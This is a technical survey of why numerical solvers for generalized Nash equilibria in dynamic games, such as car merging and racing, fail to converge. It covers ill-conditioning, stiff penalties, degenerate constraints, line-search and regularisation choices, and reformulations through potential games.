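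The condition number of a matrix bounds how much a relative error in the data can grow in the solution of a linear system. Computers normally carry about 16 significant digits, and solving a system with condition number $10^k$ can lose about $k$ of them.

Rabbani and colleagues attribute poor conditioning to the tight coupling between players, and their separation game shows how it arises. Its joint matrix is

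$$\begin{bmatrix} 2+w & -w \\ -w & 2+w \end{bmatrix}.$$

If both velocities rise by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same and only the goals and effort matter, which gives the eigenvalue 2. If the velocities move apart, the gap penalty matters too, and the eigenvalue is $2 + 2w$. The condition number is the ratio of the two eigenvalues, $1 + w$. At $w = 1000$ it is 1,001, so a direct solver loses about three digits, which is harmless. Best-response iteration needs thousands of sweeps in the same game because it makes slow progress in the direction with the small eigenvalue.

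When a penalty enforces the gap, the gap at the equilibrium differs from its target by $1/(2(1+w))$. Reducing this error by a factor of ten makes the condition number ten times as large.

The linear algebra has a simple remedy. Treat the penalty force $y = w\,(v_1 - v_2 - \tfrac12)$ as an unknown of its own. The joint matrix in $(v_1, v_2, y)$ becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1/w \end{bmatrix},$$

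and its condition number is about 3.7 for any large $w$. In the limit $w \to \infty$, the last row is a hard constraint and $y$ is its multiplier. The cost is one extra unknown for each penalty term.

### Stiff penalties in nonlinear games

In a nonlinear game, a large penalty makes the quadratic approximation accurate only for short steps, even if the linear solves are exact. This is because the penalty's curvature appears abruptly where the constraint starts to be violated.

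Le Cleac'h and colleagues encountered this when they enforced constraints in iLQGames through a penalty $\tfrac12\rho\, C^2$. iLQGames is a solver that repeatedly approximates the game by a linear-quadratic one and computes feedback strategies for it. The computed solution violates a binding constraint by about $\lambda/\rho$, where $\lambda$ is the constraint's multiplier in the exact solution. With $\rho = 10^2$, the violation can therefore meet their tolerance of $10^{-3}$ only if $\lambda$ is below about $0.1$.

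That penalty was enough for highway merging. At an intersection with two or four players, the violation stopped falling before it reached the tolerance, so the penalty was raised to $10^3$. The two-player case then took about twice as long as the three-player case, and the four-player case about five times as long. More players would slow the solver anyway, but the two-player game was slower than the three-player one, which suggests that the higher penalty also slowed it.

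The multiplier updates in ALGAMES remove the need for such large penalties but add an outer loop. A fixed penalty has to suit every scene a car encounters.

The other common remedy is regularisation, which adds $\epsilon$ to the diagonal. In the separation game with $w = 1000$, $\epsilon = 100$ reduces the condition number from 1,001 to about 21. But the step in the weak direction is then only 2% of the full Newton step, so the solver becomes almost as slow in that direction as best-response iteration.

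*Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* therefore uses nearly the smallest shift that gives each player's matrix the required signs of curvature. The usual procedure multiplies the shift by ten until the test succeeds, which can overshoot by almost a factor of ten. A binary search avoids this. Narrowing an interval of length 1 to a tolerance of 0.001 takes ten further factorisations, which take little computation because the sparsity pattern does not change.

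### Constraints with dependent gradients

Ferris and Munson, who work on PATH, classify difficult models as ill-defined, poorly scaled or singular. Singular models are common in games. Giving each player a separate multiplier for a shared constraint produces duplicate rows, as *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) also notes, and using a common multiplier removes them. The system can still be singular if a single player's constraints have dependent gradients.

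Suppose that a car has one control $u$, its acceleration. It cannot brake harder than $u = -1$, and only $u \le -1$ keeps it clear of the car in front. Both limits bind at $u = -1$. With multipliers $\lambda_a$ for the brakes and $\lambda_b$ for the gap, the first-order condition is

$$J'(u) - \lambda_a + \lambda_b = 0.$$

When two binding constraints have opposite gradients, the stationarity condition determines only the difference between their multipliers, so adding the same number to both changes nothing, and the Newton matrix is singular. The gradients must be dependent whenever the constraints that bind up to some step outnumber the car's controls up to that step. At each step, a car has two controls, and a neighbour represented by two circles can add as many as four distance constraints. In a model where a control changes the speed first and the position one step later, no control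 can affect the distance at the first step, so a distance constraint that binds there has a zero gradient in the controls.

One remedy for dependent constraints is to leave the redundant ones out of the active set, which requires a test for dependence at each iteration. Another is to regularise the multiplier rows, so that the linear system has a unique solution even though the multipliers are not unique. Each regularised step satisfies the linearised constraints only approximately, and the method loses its fast final convergence if the regularisation does not shrink to zero.

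Regularisation has to reach the rows of dependent constraint gradients to repair them. The inertia correction shifts only a player's curvature block, so it cannot do this, and the accompanying theory assumes that such gradients do not occur. Fridovich-Keil adds $\epsilon$ to the whole diagonal, including the multiplier rows. Zhu and Borrelli describe PATH as having no explicit regularisation. But *PATHNLP*, a manual page for PATH in the GAMS modelling system, lists a "proximal perturbation" that starts at zero by default and a setting for rank deficiency in the pivoting. Users can therefore turn some regularisation on.

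### Constraints that barely bind

A constraint barely binds when it holds with equality but has a zero multiplier. In a single convex problem this is a minor nuisance, but in a game it can separate a case with an equilibrium from one without. *Stability for Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2024) gives an example with a parameter $p$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
J^1 &= (u^1)^2 + 3u^1u^2 - p\,u^1, && u^1 \ge 0,\\
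J^2 &= \tfrac32 (u^2)^2 + 2u^1u^2 + 2p\,u^2, && u^2 \le 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Each player's problem is strictly convex with one simple constraint. If $p < 0$, the only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, where both constraints bind with positive multipliers. At $p = 0$, the point $(0,0)$ is still an equilibrium, but both multipliers are zero. If $p > 0$, neither constraint binds, and the players' optimality conditions become $2u^1 + 3u^2 = p$ and $2u^1 + 3u^2 = -2p$. These equations have no common solution, so no equilibrium exists.

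The joint matrix has two rows equal to $(2, 3)$. These identical rows do not matter as long as the limits bind firmly. When the limits barely bind, the solver may treat each one as binding or not, so the matrix has to be well behaved in every combination. Checking only the active set that the solver found would miss the problem. No solution exists for $p > 0$, so no remedy can produce one.

*On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) proves that normalised KKT points are nondegenerate in a typical game. A binding constraint therefore rarely has a multiplier of exactly zero, and a small change to the game removes such cases. However, a robot that replans many times per second solves a series of slightly different games. When a constraint starts or stops binding, its multiplier and slack are both close to zero, so the robot often has to solve nearly degenerate problems.

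### Interior-point parameters near zero

Interior-point methods replace complementarity by $w_j\lambda_j = \tau$ and let $\tau$ go to zero. In the last step of the pushing game with the limit $u \le b$, the Newton matrix in the unknowns $(u, w, \lambda)$ is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \lambda & w \end{bmatrix},$$

with determinant $2w + \lambda$.

Eliminating $w$ and $\lambda$ reduces the system to the single entry $2 + \lambda/w$, which grows as $\tau$ shrinks. If $b = 1/4$ and $\tau = 10^{-6}$, the limit binds firmly and $\lambda/w$ is about 250,000. A system that also contained an unconstrained control with curvature 2 would then have a condition number of about 125,000. In the larger matrix, the determinant approaches $1/2$ and no entry diverges as $\tau$ shrinks. This is a reason to accept the extra slacks and multipliers that make Fridovich-Keil's systems large.

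The larger matrix does not help when the limit barely binds. At $b = 1/2$, both $w$ and $\lambda$ shrink with $\sqrt\tau$, and the determinant is $2\sqrt{2\tau}$, or about $0.003$ at $\tau = 10^{-6}$. The error in the computed push is $0.0007$, compared with $0.000002$ when the limit binds firmly. Stopping at a larger $\tau$ avoids the near-singular matrix but makes the push even less accurate. Adapting $\tau$, as Fridovich-Keil's solver does, requires extra rounds whenever the solver has reduced $\tau$ too quickly.

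Passing the stacked KKT conditions to a general-purpose optimiser such as IPOPT makes the same difficulty worse. Le Cleac'h and colleagues note that the conditions $w \ge 0$, $\lambda \ge 0$ and $w\lambda = 0$ have no interior, because no point with $w > 0$ and $\lambda > 0$ satisfies them. The gradients of these conditions are also linearly dependent at every solution. Where $w = 0$, for example, the gradient of $w\lambda$ is a multiple of the gradient of $w$. Optimisers usually relax the product condition and tighten it in stages, but Le Cleac'h and colleagues warn that this may be too slow for a controller that has to re-solve continually.

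### Long rollouts of unstable dynamics

Suppose that a single player controls $x_{k+1} = a x_k + u_k$ and minimises $\tfrac12 x_N^2 + \tfrac12\sum_k u_k^2$. The first control changes the final state by a factor $a^{N-1}$. With the states eliminated, the condition number is

$$1 + \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} a^{2j}.$$

With the states eliminated, the condition number for $a = 1$ is 21 at 20 steps and 41 at 40. For $a = 1.2$ it is about 3,300 at 20 steps and 4.9 million at 40. With the states kept as unknowns, each equation contains only the coefficients $1$ and $a$, and in this example the condition number stays below a fixed bound for every horizon. However, the resulting sparse system is larger and requires initial states and costates.

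Another remedy, often used in single-player control, is to write $u_k = -Kx_k + v_k$ with a stabilising gain $K$ and optimise over $v$. In a game, this leaves the open-loop equilibria unchanged if $x$ is a player's own state, which its rivals cannot affect. If the players share the state, a control of this form reacts when a rival deviates, so a Nash equilibrium in the sequences $v$ is generally not an open-loop equilibrium in the original controls.

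When the players share an unstable state, keeping the states in the system does not solve the problem either. In the pushing game with dynamics $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u^1_k + u^2_k$ over 20 steps, the players' costates differ by 1 at the end because their targets are 0 and 1. The backward recursion multiplies this difference by 1.2 at each step, so at the first step their pushes differ by about 32 and largely oppose each other. The same factor multiplies any error in a player's target. This sensitivity is a property of the equilibrium, so removing it requires changing the game, for example by shortening the horizon.

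### Badly scaled variables

The choice of units alone can make a well-conditioned game look ill-conditioned. In the separation game with $w = 2$, the condition number is 3, but it rises to about 1.3 million if player 2's velocity is measured in millimetres per unit of time and player 1's in metres per unit of time.

An exact Newton step does not depend on the units, but the safeguards added to it do. With these units, player 2's curvature is $4 \times 10^{-6}$, so a regularisation of $0.001$ would shrink its step about 250-fold if player 1's strategy were held fixed. A merit function that sums squared residuals would give player 2 almost no weight, because the change of units makes its residual 1,000 times smaller. Ferris and Munson use PATH's output to detect such problems. Le Cleac'h and colleagues scaled their driving games so that speeds and displacements had similar magnitudes.

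Rescaling variables takes almost no computation and does not change the equilibria. But if the players have a common multiplier on a shared constraint, rescaling one player's cost, for example by a factor of ten, moves the normalised equilibrium, as in the road-sharing game. A solver can safely rescale the rows of the linearised system instead, since that leaves the step unchanged.

### Track coordinates in tight turns

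Racing games often describe a car's position by its progress $s$ along the centre line and its sideways distance $e$ from it. The track edges are then simple bounds on $e$, and the reward for progress is linear in $s$. For a car with speed $v$ and direction of travel $\theta$ relative to the track, progress follows

$$\dot s = \frac{v\cos\theta}{1 - e\,\kappa(s)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the centre line. The denominator is zero at the centre of the turn, where every point of the arc is equally close.

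Problems can start before a car reaches that point. In a turn of radius 10 metres, a car 8 metres inside the centre line has a denominator of $0.2$. The second derivative of $\dot s$ with respect to $e$, which enters the Newton matrix, is then 125 times its value on the centre line. Even if the track is too narrow for a car to get there, a solver's intermediate guesses may fall outside the track edges. Zhu and Borrelli found that most failures with these coordinates occurred at the entrance to a chicane, where the turns are tight.

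Their remedy is to describe the car's motion in ordinary $x$ and $y$ coordinates, which have no singularity, and to add an approximate progress variable $\bar s$ whose speed is an extra control. A heavily weighted cost term keeps $\bar s$ near the car's true progress. A bound on the extra control prevents $\bar s$ from jumping to a distant part of the track where that term is also small. In 500 random starts with a simple car model and 25 steps, DG-SQP's success rate rose from about 1% to more than 85%.

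The method adds a third control per car, which makes the system 50% larger when the states are eliminated. It also brings back a stiff penalty and solves a slightly different game. In a comparison over 15 steps with a more detailed car model, the median normalised squared difference between the controls from the two formulations was $0.03$, compared with $0.00001$ between two different solvers applied to the exact game. The final order of the cars was still the same in all the examples that Zhu and Borrelli inspected, including the ones that differed most. The benefit also depends on the solver. With the detailed car model, PATH solved the reformulated game far less often than DG-SQP and sometimes ended at an infeasible point after starting from a feasible one.

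## Why the iterations fail to converge

An accurate linear solve gives the step direction, but choosing the step length requires a measure of progress. With one player, the cost plus a penalty for violated constraints serves as that measure, whereas a game has no equivalent.

### No common cost to descend

Lowering every player's cost at each step sounds like a natural rule, but it can keep a solver away from the equilibrium. Diao, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *A sequential linear complementarity problem method for generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, give a two-player example:

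$$J^1 = \tfrac12 (u^1)^2 + u^1u^2, \qquad J^2 = \tfrac12 (u^2)^2 + 2u^1u^2.$$

The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, where both costs are zero. At the starting point $(1, -1.5)$ the costs are $-1$ and $-1.875$, so both must increase for the iterations to reach the equilibrium. The sum of the costs is not a reliable measure of progress either, since its minimum is generally not an equilibrium.

Solvers track the residual $F$ of the joint conditions, often through $\tfrac12\|F\|^2$. If the Jacobian $\nabla F$ is exact and invertible, a short enough Newton step always reduces $\tfrac12\|F\|^2$. But the gradient of this function, $\nabla F^\top F$, can also vanish where the Jacobian is singular and $F$ is not zero. A solver that accepts only steps that reduce the residual can get stuck at such a point.

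One player with one variable is enough to see this. Let the cost be $\tfrac14 z^4 - z^2 + 2z$, which gives the stationarity condition

$$z^3 - 2z + 2 = 0.$$

The only real root is $z \approx -1.77$, the minimum of the cost. Newton's method from $z = 0$ goes to $1$, then back to $0$, and repeats this forever. Iterations from nearby starting points converge to the same cycle. For example, from $0.1$ the method goes to $1.014$, $0.080$, $1.009$ and $0.052$.

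Shortening each step until it reduces the residual breaks the cycle, but the iterates still do not reach the root. They converge to $z = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.816$, a local minimum of the squared residual, where the residual is $0.91$.

A single-player optimiser would avoid both failures. The first step, from $0$ to $1$, raises the cost from $0$ to $1.25$, so the optimiser would reject it and go downhill to the left, which leads to the root. A solver that checks only the residual accepts the step, because the residual falls from $2$ to $1$.

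The step points the wrong way because the cost has negative curvature at $z = 0$. *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026) describes the same effect in games, where negative eigenvalues of the joint Jacobian can draw Newton solvers to maxima or saddle points. A game solver can still check each player's own curvature. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* proves that, if the coupling between players is weak enough, its curvature correction makes the iterations unstable at points where some player's curvature is negative, so they tend to move away from those points.

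The correction can make the next step very long. It adds nearly the smallest shift that makes the curvature positive, which at $z = 0$ is just over $2$. With a tolerance of $0.001$, the remaining curvature is at most $0.001$, and the next step lands at $-2{,}000$ or below. In this example Newton's method returns to the root in about 20 steps. With cars on a track, a step that long could end far outside the region where the linearisation is valid.

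### What symmetrising costs

DG-SQP replaces the asymmetric matrix $L$ of second derivatives with a symmetric matrix $\hat L$. The chaser-evader game with $b = 2$ is a bad case for this. Its conditions are $v_1 - 2v_2 = 0$ and $v_2 + 2v_1 = 0$, so

$$L = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12(L + L^\top) = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Averaging removes the interaction between the players. The quadratic program then maps $(v_1, v_2)$ to $(2v_2, -2v_1)$, as simultaneous best responses would. Starting from $(1,0)$, the iterates are $(0,-2)$ and then $(-4,0)$, and each step doubles the distance from the equilibrium. Newton's method with the true $L$ reaches the equilibrium in one step.

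As with simultaneous best responses, the best shorter step is a fifth of the full one, and even then each iteration reduces the squared residual only to $0.8$ of its previous value. Reducing the residual itself to a ten-thousandth of its initial value takes 83 iterations. For general $b$, the best factor for the squared residual is $b^2/(1+b^2)$, so the same reduction takes about 1,850 iterations when $b = 10$.

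Zhu and Borrelli's convergence theorem does not cover this case, because it requires $\hat L$ to start close to the true $L$, and here the two differ by $b$ at every point. Full steps converge only for $b < 1$.

The symmetrised step can also point in a direction where the residual rises immediately. At a point with no constraints in play, let $r$ be the vector of the players' gradients and $p$ the step. Zhu and Borrelli show that the slope of $\tfrac12\|r\|^2$ along $p$ is

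$$-\|r\|^2 + r^\top (L - \hat L)\,p.$$

The second term can outweigh the first. Suppose that $b = 4$ and that the evader dislikes effort four times as much as the chaser, so its cost is $2v_2^2 + 4v_1v_2$. At $(0, -\tfrac14)$ the gradients are $(1,-1)$ and the step is $(-1, \tfrac14)$. After a fraction $\alpha$ of it, the squared residual $\|r\|^2$ is

$$2 + 2\alpha + 13\alpha^2,$$

which is larger than its starting value of $2$ for every positive $\alpha$. A solver that accepts only decreases can go nowhere from this point, although the game has exactly one equilibrium. Any $\alpha$ below $2/17$ would in fact have brought the players closer to it.

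### Letting the residual rise

DG-SQP and PATH avoid some of these traps by taking several full steps without a check and demanding a decrease only occasionally. Newton's method on the cubic from $z = 2$ shows what this can achieve:

| Point $z$ | 2 | 1.40 | 0.90 | −1.29 | −2.11 | −1.83 | −1.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of residual | 6 | 1.94 | 0.93 | 2.44 | 3.13 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

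The method reaches the root only because it allows the residual to more than triple after the third point. A monotone line search, which requires the residual to decrease at every step, would shorten the step from $0.90$ and end at the false minimum. Steps taken without this requirement can also fail, as in the endless cycle from $z = 0$.

Zhu and Borrelli measured how much this matters with an ablation study, in which they changed one component of DG-SQP at a time. Two cars raced on an L-shaped track over a horizon of 25 steps. They started within 1.2 car lengths of each other, at speeds that differed by at most 25%. Each version of the solver ran from 100 random starts:

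| Version | Runs that converged |
|---|---|
| full DG-SQP | 94 |
| merit function based on the sum of the players' costs | 89 |
| monotone line search | 35 |

The line search clearly matters. The gap between 94 and 89 is small enough to be chance, which is a little surprising because the sum of the costs should be a poor guide. In these races each car gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. If all the progress weights are equal, these terms cancel in the sum, leaving mostly control effort and constraint violations. The difference may be small because the solver uses the merit function only at the checked steps.

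In an earlier conference paper, Zhu and Borrelli tested a more asymmetric race, in which only the front car was penalised for not matching the other car's sideways position. They ran 200 trials on a track with a 90-degree turn, again with 25 steps. With occasional line-search checks and a merit function that included constraint violations, the median final stationarity residual was $0.0009$, just inside the tolerance of $0.001$. With a monotone line search and a merit function without the constraint term, it was $19.76$. Both components changed together, so the effect of each cannot be determined from these trials, but the later ablation suggests that the line search caused most of the difference.

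### Regularisation decides the step length

The weight $\epsilon$ that DG-SQP adds to the diagonal of $\hat L$ matters even more. Zhu and Borrelli ran the same kind of race from 100 starts for each combination of five initial weights (0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 1,000) and five decay factors between 0.5 and 1. Without regularisation, no run converged. With a constant weight, only one of the nonzero values gave a non-negligible success rate. With a decaying weight, DG-SQP solved more than 80% of the games over a fairly wide range of settings, and the best results came from large initial weights and slow decay.

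The cubic suggests why. At $z = 0$ the curvature is $-2$, which DG-SQP would replace by zero. The quadratic program then minimises $2p$, which has no solution unless a constraint limits the step. With a weight of $\epsilon = 0.1$ the step is $-20$, with $\epsilon = 1$ it is $-2$, and with $\epsilon = 1{,}000$ it is $-0.002$. Reaching the root with a constant weight of $1{,}000$ would take more than a thousand steps. Racing games have similar flat directions because the reward for progress is linear, and no single weight is likely to suit both the early and the late iterations.

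Regularisation can also correct the direction of a step. In the game where every step from $(0,-\tfrac14)$ raised the residual, $\epsilon = 1$ is enough to make short steps reduce it from every point. When the players are strongly opposed, however, letting $\epsilon$ decay can stop full steps from converging. In the chaser-evader game with $b = 2$, full steps converge only while $\epsilon$ is above $1.5$, and below that value convergence depends on the line search again.

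### Active sets that keep switching

Inequalities add a different kind of cycle. Suppose that three players each choose a number $u^i \ge 0$, and that each has one rival. Player 1's rival is player 3, player 2's is player 1, and player 3's is player 2. Each player's cost is

$$\tfrac12 (u^i)^2 + 2u^i u^{\text{rival}} - u^i,$$

so each would like to choose $1$ minus twice its rival's number. The only equilibrium has all three at $1/3$.

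A simple active-set method guesses which players are above zero, solves the linear equations for them, and then corrects every wrong guess at once. A player whose number comes out negative goes to zero, and a player at zero who would gain by increasing its number is released. Starting from the guess that players 1 and 3 are above zero, the method does the following:

| Players assumed above zero | Their solution | Correction |
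|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | $u^1 = -1,\ u^3 = 1$ | player 1 to zero, player 2 released |
| 2 and 3 | $u^2 = 1,\ u^3 = -1$ | player 3 to zero, player 1 released |
| 1 and 2 | $u^1 = 1,\ u^2 = -1$ | player 2 to zero, player 3 released |

The last correction restores the first guess, so the iterations repeat. Every linear solve was exact, so solver error did not cause the cycle. PATH finds the equilibrium because it changes one bound at a time and works out the effect on the rest of the solution before changing another bound.

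In a driving game, the constraints that switch between active and inactive are mostly collision limits at different time steps. An iteration that separates two cars at one time step can push them together a few time steps later. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* updates its active set at every iteration and softens the switching with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as a car approaches a constraint that is not yet active. The barrier pushes the iterates away from the boundary before they cross it. It does not guarantee that the active set will settle, and the paper's convergence theorem assumes a fixed active set.

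Oscillation is common in practice. In their conference paper, Zhu and Borrelli ran DG-SQP 2,400 times on curved stretches of track, with horizons of 10 to 25 steps. It failed 92 times, always by reaching the limit of 50 iterations, and 74 of these failures occurred at the longest horizon. In many of the failed runs, the iterates oscillated and never met the stationarity test. Zhu and Borrelli do not identify the cause, which could be switching constraints, steps that are too long, or both. Most of the failed runs still ended with plans that satisfied the constraints, so a robot could use them even though they are not an equilibrium.

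### Starting guesses

Le Cleac'h and colleagues found that when ALGAMES failed on a merging problem, the cause was typically its initial guess, a simulation of the cars with no control input. There, a faster car drives through a slower one ahead, since nothing prevents it. The solver then has to separate the two trajectories, but in the failed cases it stays where the cars overlap. They suspect that the road boundaries make separation hard, because the cars would first have to leave the road by a wide margin to get around each other.

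They suggest trying several random guesses in parallel and rejecting those in which the cars' paths are badly entangled. This seems sensible and quick on a multi-core processor, but they did not test it.

In their harder tests, Zhu and Borrelli started each car from a better guess, a plan that tracked a precomputed racing line, although these plans also ignored the other car. They also propose training a neural network on solved games to predict an equilibrium from the starting positions. The network would learn only from games that the solver could already handle, so it might help least with the games that most need a good guess.

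### Several equilibria

The starting guess also matters when a game has several isolated equilibria. Le Cleac'h and colleagues ran ALGAMES from 20 random starting trajectories on a merging problem with collision costs but no hard constraints. The runs ended in two distinct solutions, one with the merging car in front and one with it behind. ALGAMES typically converges to the equilibrium nearest its initial guess, as it does in linear-quadratic games. This keeps a car that repeatedly re-solves the game from switching between equilibria at every step.

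*Local Generalized Nash Equilibria With Nonconvex Coupling Constraints* (Scarabaggio, Carli and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which two players each choose a number and want it to be near zero, but the point formed by the two numbers cannot lie inside a circle of radius 1. If the centre of the circle is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, there are two normalised local equilibria, at about $(0.96, 0.96)$ and $(-0.46, -0.46)$. At the first, either player could do better by switching to $-0.46$, so it is an equilibrium only against small changes.

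Scarabaggio and colleagues ran two methods that take gradient steps and project the result back onto the permitted set. From almost every start, both reached $(-0.46, -0.46)$. The other equilibrium repels them because sliding around the circle together lowers both players' costs on average, even though neither player can gain by a small move alone. Newton's method converges to either equilibrium from a close enough start, because the joint Jacobian is invertible at both.

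If the centre of the circle is $(0,0)$, every point on the circle is a normalised local equilibrium with common multiplier $1$. Requiring a common multiplier therefore does not guarantee isolated solutions when the shared constraint is not convex.

To test what happens when each car computes a different equilibrium, Le Cleac'h and colleagues gave two merging cars different initial guesses and let each run its own solver. In about a third of 100 trials, the two solutions initially differed on which car would go first. After repeated re-solving, they still differed in only two trials. This may be because road boundaries or control limits can make an equilibrium infeasible as the cars move. In those two trials, each car kept following its own equilibrium, and Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest estimating which equilibrium the other car is following.

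### No equilibrium at all

Some games have nothing to converge to. Suppose that a blocking car wants to match the sideways position of the car behind it, and the car behind wants to be as far to the side of the blocker as possible. On a road from $-1$ to $1$, the costs are

$$J^1 = (e^1 - e^2)^2, \qquad J^2 = -(e^1 - e^2)^2.$$

The blocker wants to follow the second car wherever it goes, and the second car then wants to go to the far edge, so no pair of positions satisfies both. The first-order conditions still hold whenever $e^1 = e^2$, which is the second car's worst outcome. A curvature check would reject all of these points, but it would not show whether an equilibrium exists elsewhere.

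Rosen's existence theorem does not apply because the second car's cost is not convex in its own position. If the cars could choose at random, there would be an equilibrium in which the second car picks either edge with equal probability and the blocker stays in the centre. The solvers discussed so far cannot return this equilibrium because they compute a single plan per player.

### The limits of the guarantees

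Most of the available theorems are local. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* proves quadratic convergence from a starting point sufficiently close to a local equilibrium. Its assumptions largely match those of the DG-SQP theorem, but it requires an invertible joint Jacobian instead of the condition on $\hat L$. These assumptions concern the solution, so nobody can check them before finding it, and the theorem does not specify how close the starting point must be.

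Global guarantees need assumptions about every point that the solver may visit. Diao and colleagues linearise the joint conditions and solve a linear complementarity problem at each step, much as PATH does. Their merit function also includes a term for complementary slackness, which DG-SQP's merit function leaves out. They prove that it falls along every such step if $L$ has a bounded inverse and, for some $\beta > 0$,

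$$y^\top G L^{-1} E\, y \;\ge\; \beta\,\|G^\top y\|^2 \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Here $y$ is a change in the multipliers, $G$ is the Jacobian of all the constraints, and $E$ collects each player's own constraint gradients. The condition requires that raising the multipliers reduces the constrained quantities on balance, after the players have reacted to each other.

The road-sharing game satisfies this condition with $\beta = 1/4$, even though separate multipliers make its joint Jacobian singular. If the chaser and the evader share a limit on $v_1 + v_2$ and have separate multipliers, the condition fails for every $b > 0$. With $b = 2$, raising only the chaser's multiplier by one unit slows the chaser by $1/5$, but the evader reacts by speeding up by $2/5$, so $v_1 + v_2$ increases.

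Scarabaggio and colleagues prove convergence for some nonconvex shared constraints if the players' stacked gradients are monotone. Costs that penalise closeness between cars generally violate this condition, which is a weak form of Rosen's uniqueness condition. The theorem for the simpler of their two methods also requires the strong monotonicity constant to be at least as large as the Lipschitz constant. This is possible only if the gradient map is a multiple of the identity plus a constant, so the players cannot interact through their costs. Their second method does not require this relation between the constants.

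A fast method that always works is unlikely to exist. Le Cleac'h and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou on one-shot games with finitely many options. Such games always have an equilibrium if players may randomise, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time for every game, and the result is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. Dynamic games with continuous controls and collision constraints are harder still, since they may not even have an equilibrium. The 2009 result concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with ALGAMES solving almost all of its merging problems. Bemporad accordingly describes solving the joint KKT system without the usual regularity assumptions as a heuristic.

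## Reformulations that remove part of the coupling

Much of the convergence trouble arises because the players have no common cost function to descend and because the solver must satisfy every player's optimality conditions at once. One can change the problem instead of improving the solver. Some games have a potential function, which gives all players a common cost function. A response map replaces one player's optimality conditions with a function that predicts that player's best response.

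### Potential games

In a potential game, such as the pushing game, a single function $P$ captures every player's gain or loss from deviating alone:

$$J^i(u^i, u^{-i}) - J^i(v^i, u^{-i}) = P(u^i, u^{-i}) - P(v^i, u^{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

Differentiating in $u^i$ gives $\nabla_{u^i} J^i = \nabla_{u^i} P$. The players' stacked gradients are therefore the gradient of $P$, and their Jacobian is the Hessian of $P$, which is symmetric. Conversely, if the players choose from a convex set and the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, then $P$ exists, and integrating the stacked gradients along any path recovers it.

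Suppose $u^*$ minimises the potential $P$ over all joint plans that satisfy the dynamics and the shared constraints. If player $i$ could lower its cost by switching to another feasible plan, $P$ would fall by the same amount, which is impossible. So $u^*$ is a generalised Nash equilibrium, and it can be found by solving one optimal control problem instead of $M$ coupled ones. This argument does not need convexity. *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* adds that an equilibrium exists whenever the potential attains its minimum.

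The separation game has a potential, because its joint matrix is symmetric:

$$P = \tfrac12(v_1-1)^2 + \tfrac12v_1^2 + \tfrac12(v_2+1)^2 + \tfrac12v_2^2 + \tfrac12w\,(v_1-v_2-\tfrac12)^2.$$

For $w = 2$, the potential has its minimum at the Nash equilibrium, $(1/3, -1/3)$. The potential contains the gap penalty once, whereas the sum of the players' costs contains it twice and has its minimum at $(0.3, -0.3)$.

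The chaser-evader game has no potential, because its off-diagonal entries are $-b$ and $b$, and a potential's mixed derivative would have to equal both. A round trip also shows this. Starting from rest, the chaser moves to velocity 1, the evader does the same, the chaser stops, and then the evader stops. The moving player's cost changes by $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12 + b$, $b - \tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ in turn. A potential would change by the same amounts, which add up to $2b$, but it must return to its starting value.

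Even when a potential exists, minimising it can miss equilibria. If the evader becomes a second chaser, with $J_2 = \tfrac12v_2^2 - b\,v_1v_2$ and $b = 2$, each player's problem is convex and $(0,0)$ is the only equilibrium, which one Newton step finds. The potential $\tfrac12v_1^2 + \tfrac12v_2^2 - 2v_1v_2$ equals $-t^2$ at $v_1 = v_2 = t$, so it has no minimum, and an optimiser would move away from the equilibrium.

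The single problem can be as large as the joint system. For three cars with private dynamics over 19 time steps, both have 570 unknowns before inequalities. The single problem's advantages are that it has a symmetric matrix and a cost function for checking whether a solver step made progress, and that it can be solved with existing optimal control software.

### Potentials in constrained dynamic games

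*Open-loop potential difference games with inequality constraints* (Prasad and Reddy, 2022) gives conditions, checkable from the players' costs, under which a game has a potential. The players share one state, and the constraints involve that state and a second kind of control that does not enter the dynamics. The game has a potential if the mixed second derivatives in the players' controls match and all players' costs have the same gradient in the state. In the linear-quadratic case, the gradient condition means that all players have the same state costs, and solving a linear complementarity problem then gives the equilibrium. All players have the same constraint multipliers and costates, so the method selects a normalised equilibrium.

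These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The pushing game fails them, because the gradients of the terminal costs are $x_2$ and $x_2 - 1$, although the game has a potential. The failure depends on how one writes the cost. Since $x_2$ is the sum of all four pushes, player 2's terminal cost $\tfrac12(x_2-1)^2$ equals $\tfrac12x_2^2$ minus the four pushes, plus a constant. With the pushes moved into the stage costs, both players have the terminal gradient $x_2$ and the conditions hold. The potential is

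$$P = \tfrac12x_2^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i,k}(u^i_k)^2 - \sum_k u^2_k,$$

and its minimum is at $x_2 = 2/5$, as before. Player 2's costate is now $2/5$ instead of $-3/5$, because the rewritten stage cost already credits each push with part of its effect.

With private dynamics the requirement is weaker, since a player's deviation moves only its own state. Bhatt, Jia and Mehr (2023), in *Strategic Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Domains*, also allow a positive weight for each player, so that a player's cost changes by a fixed multiple of the change in $P$. This covers two cars that dislike closeness to different degrees. If car $i$ has the cost $J^i = E^i + c_iD$, where $E^i$ depends only on its own plan and $D$ is a common closeness penalty, a potential is

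$$P = c_2E^1 + c_1E^2 + c_1c_2D.$$

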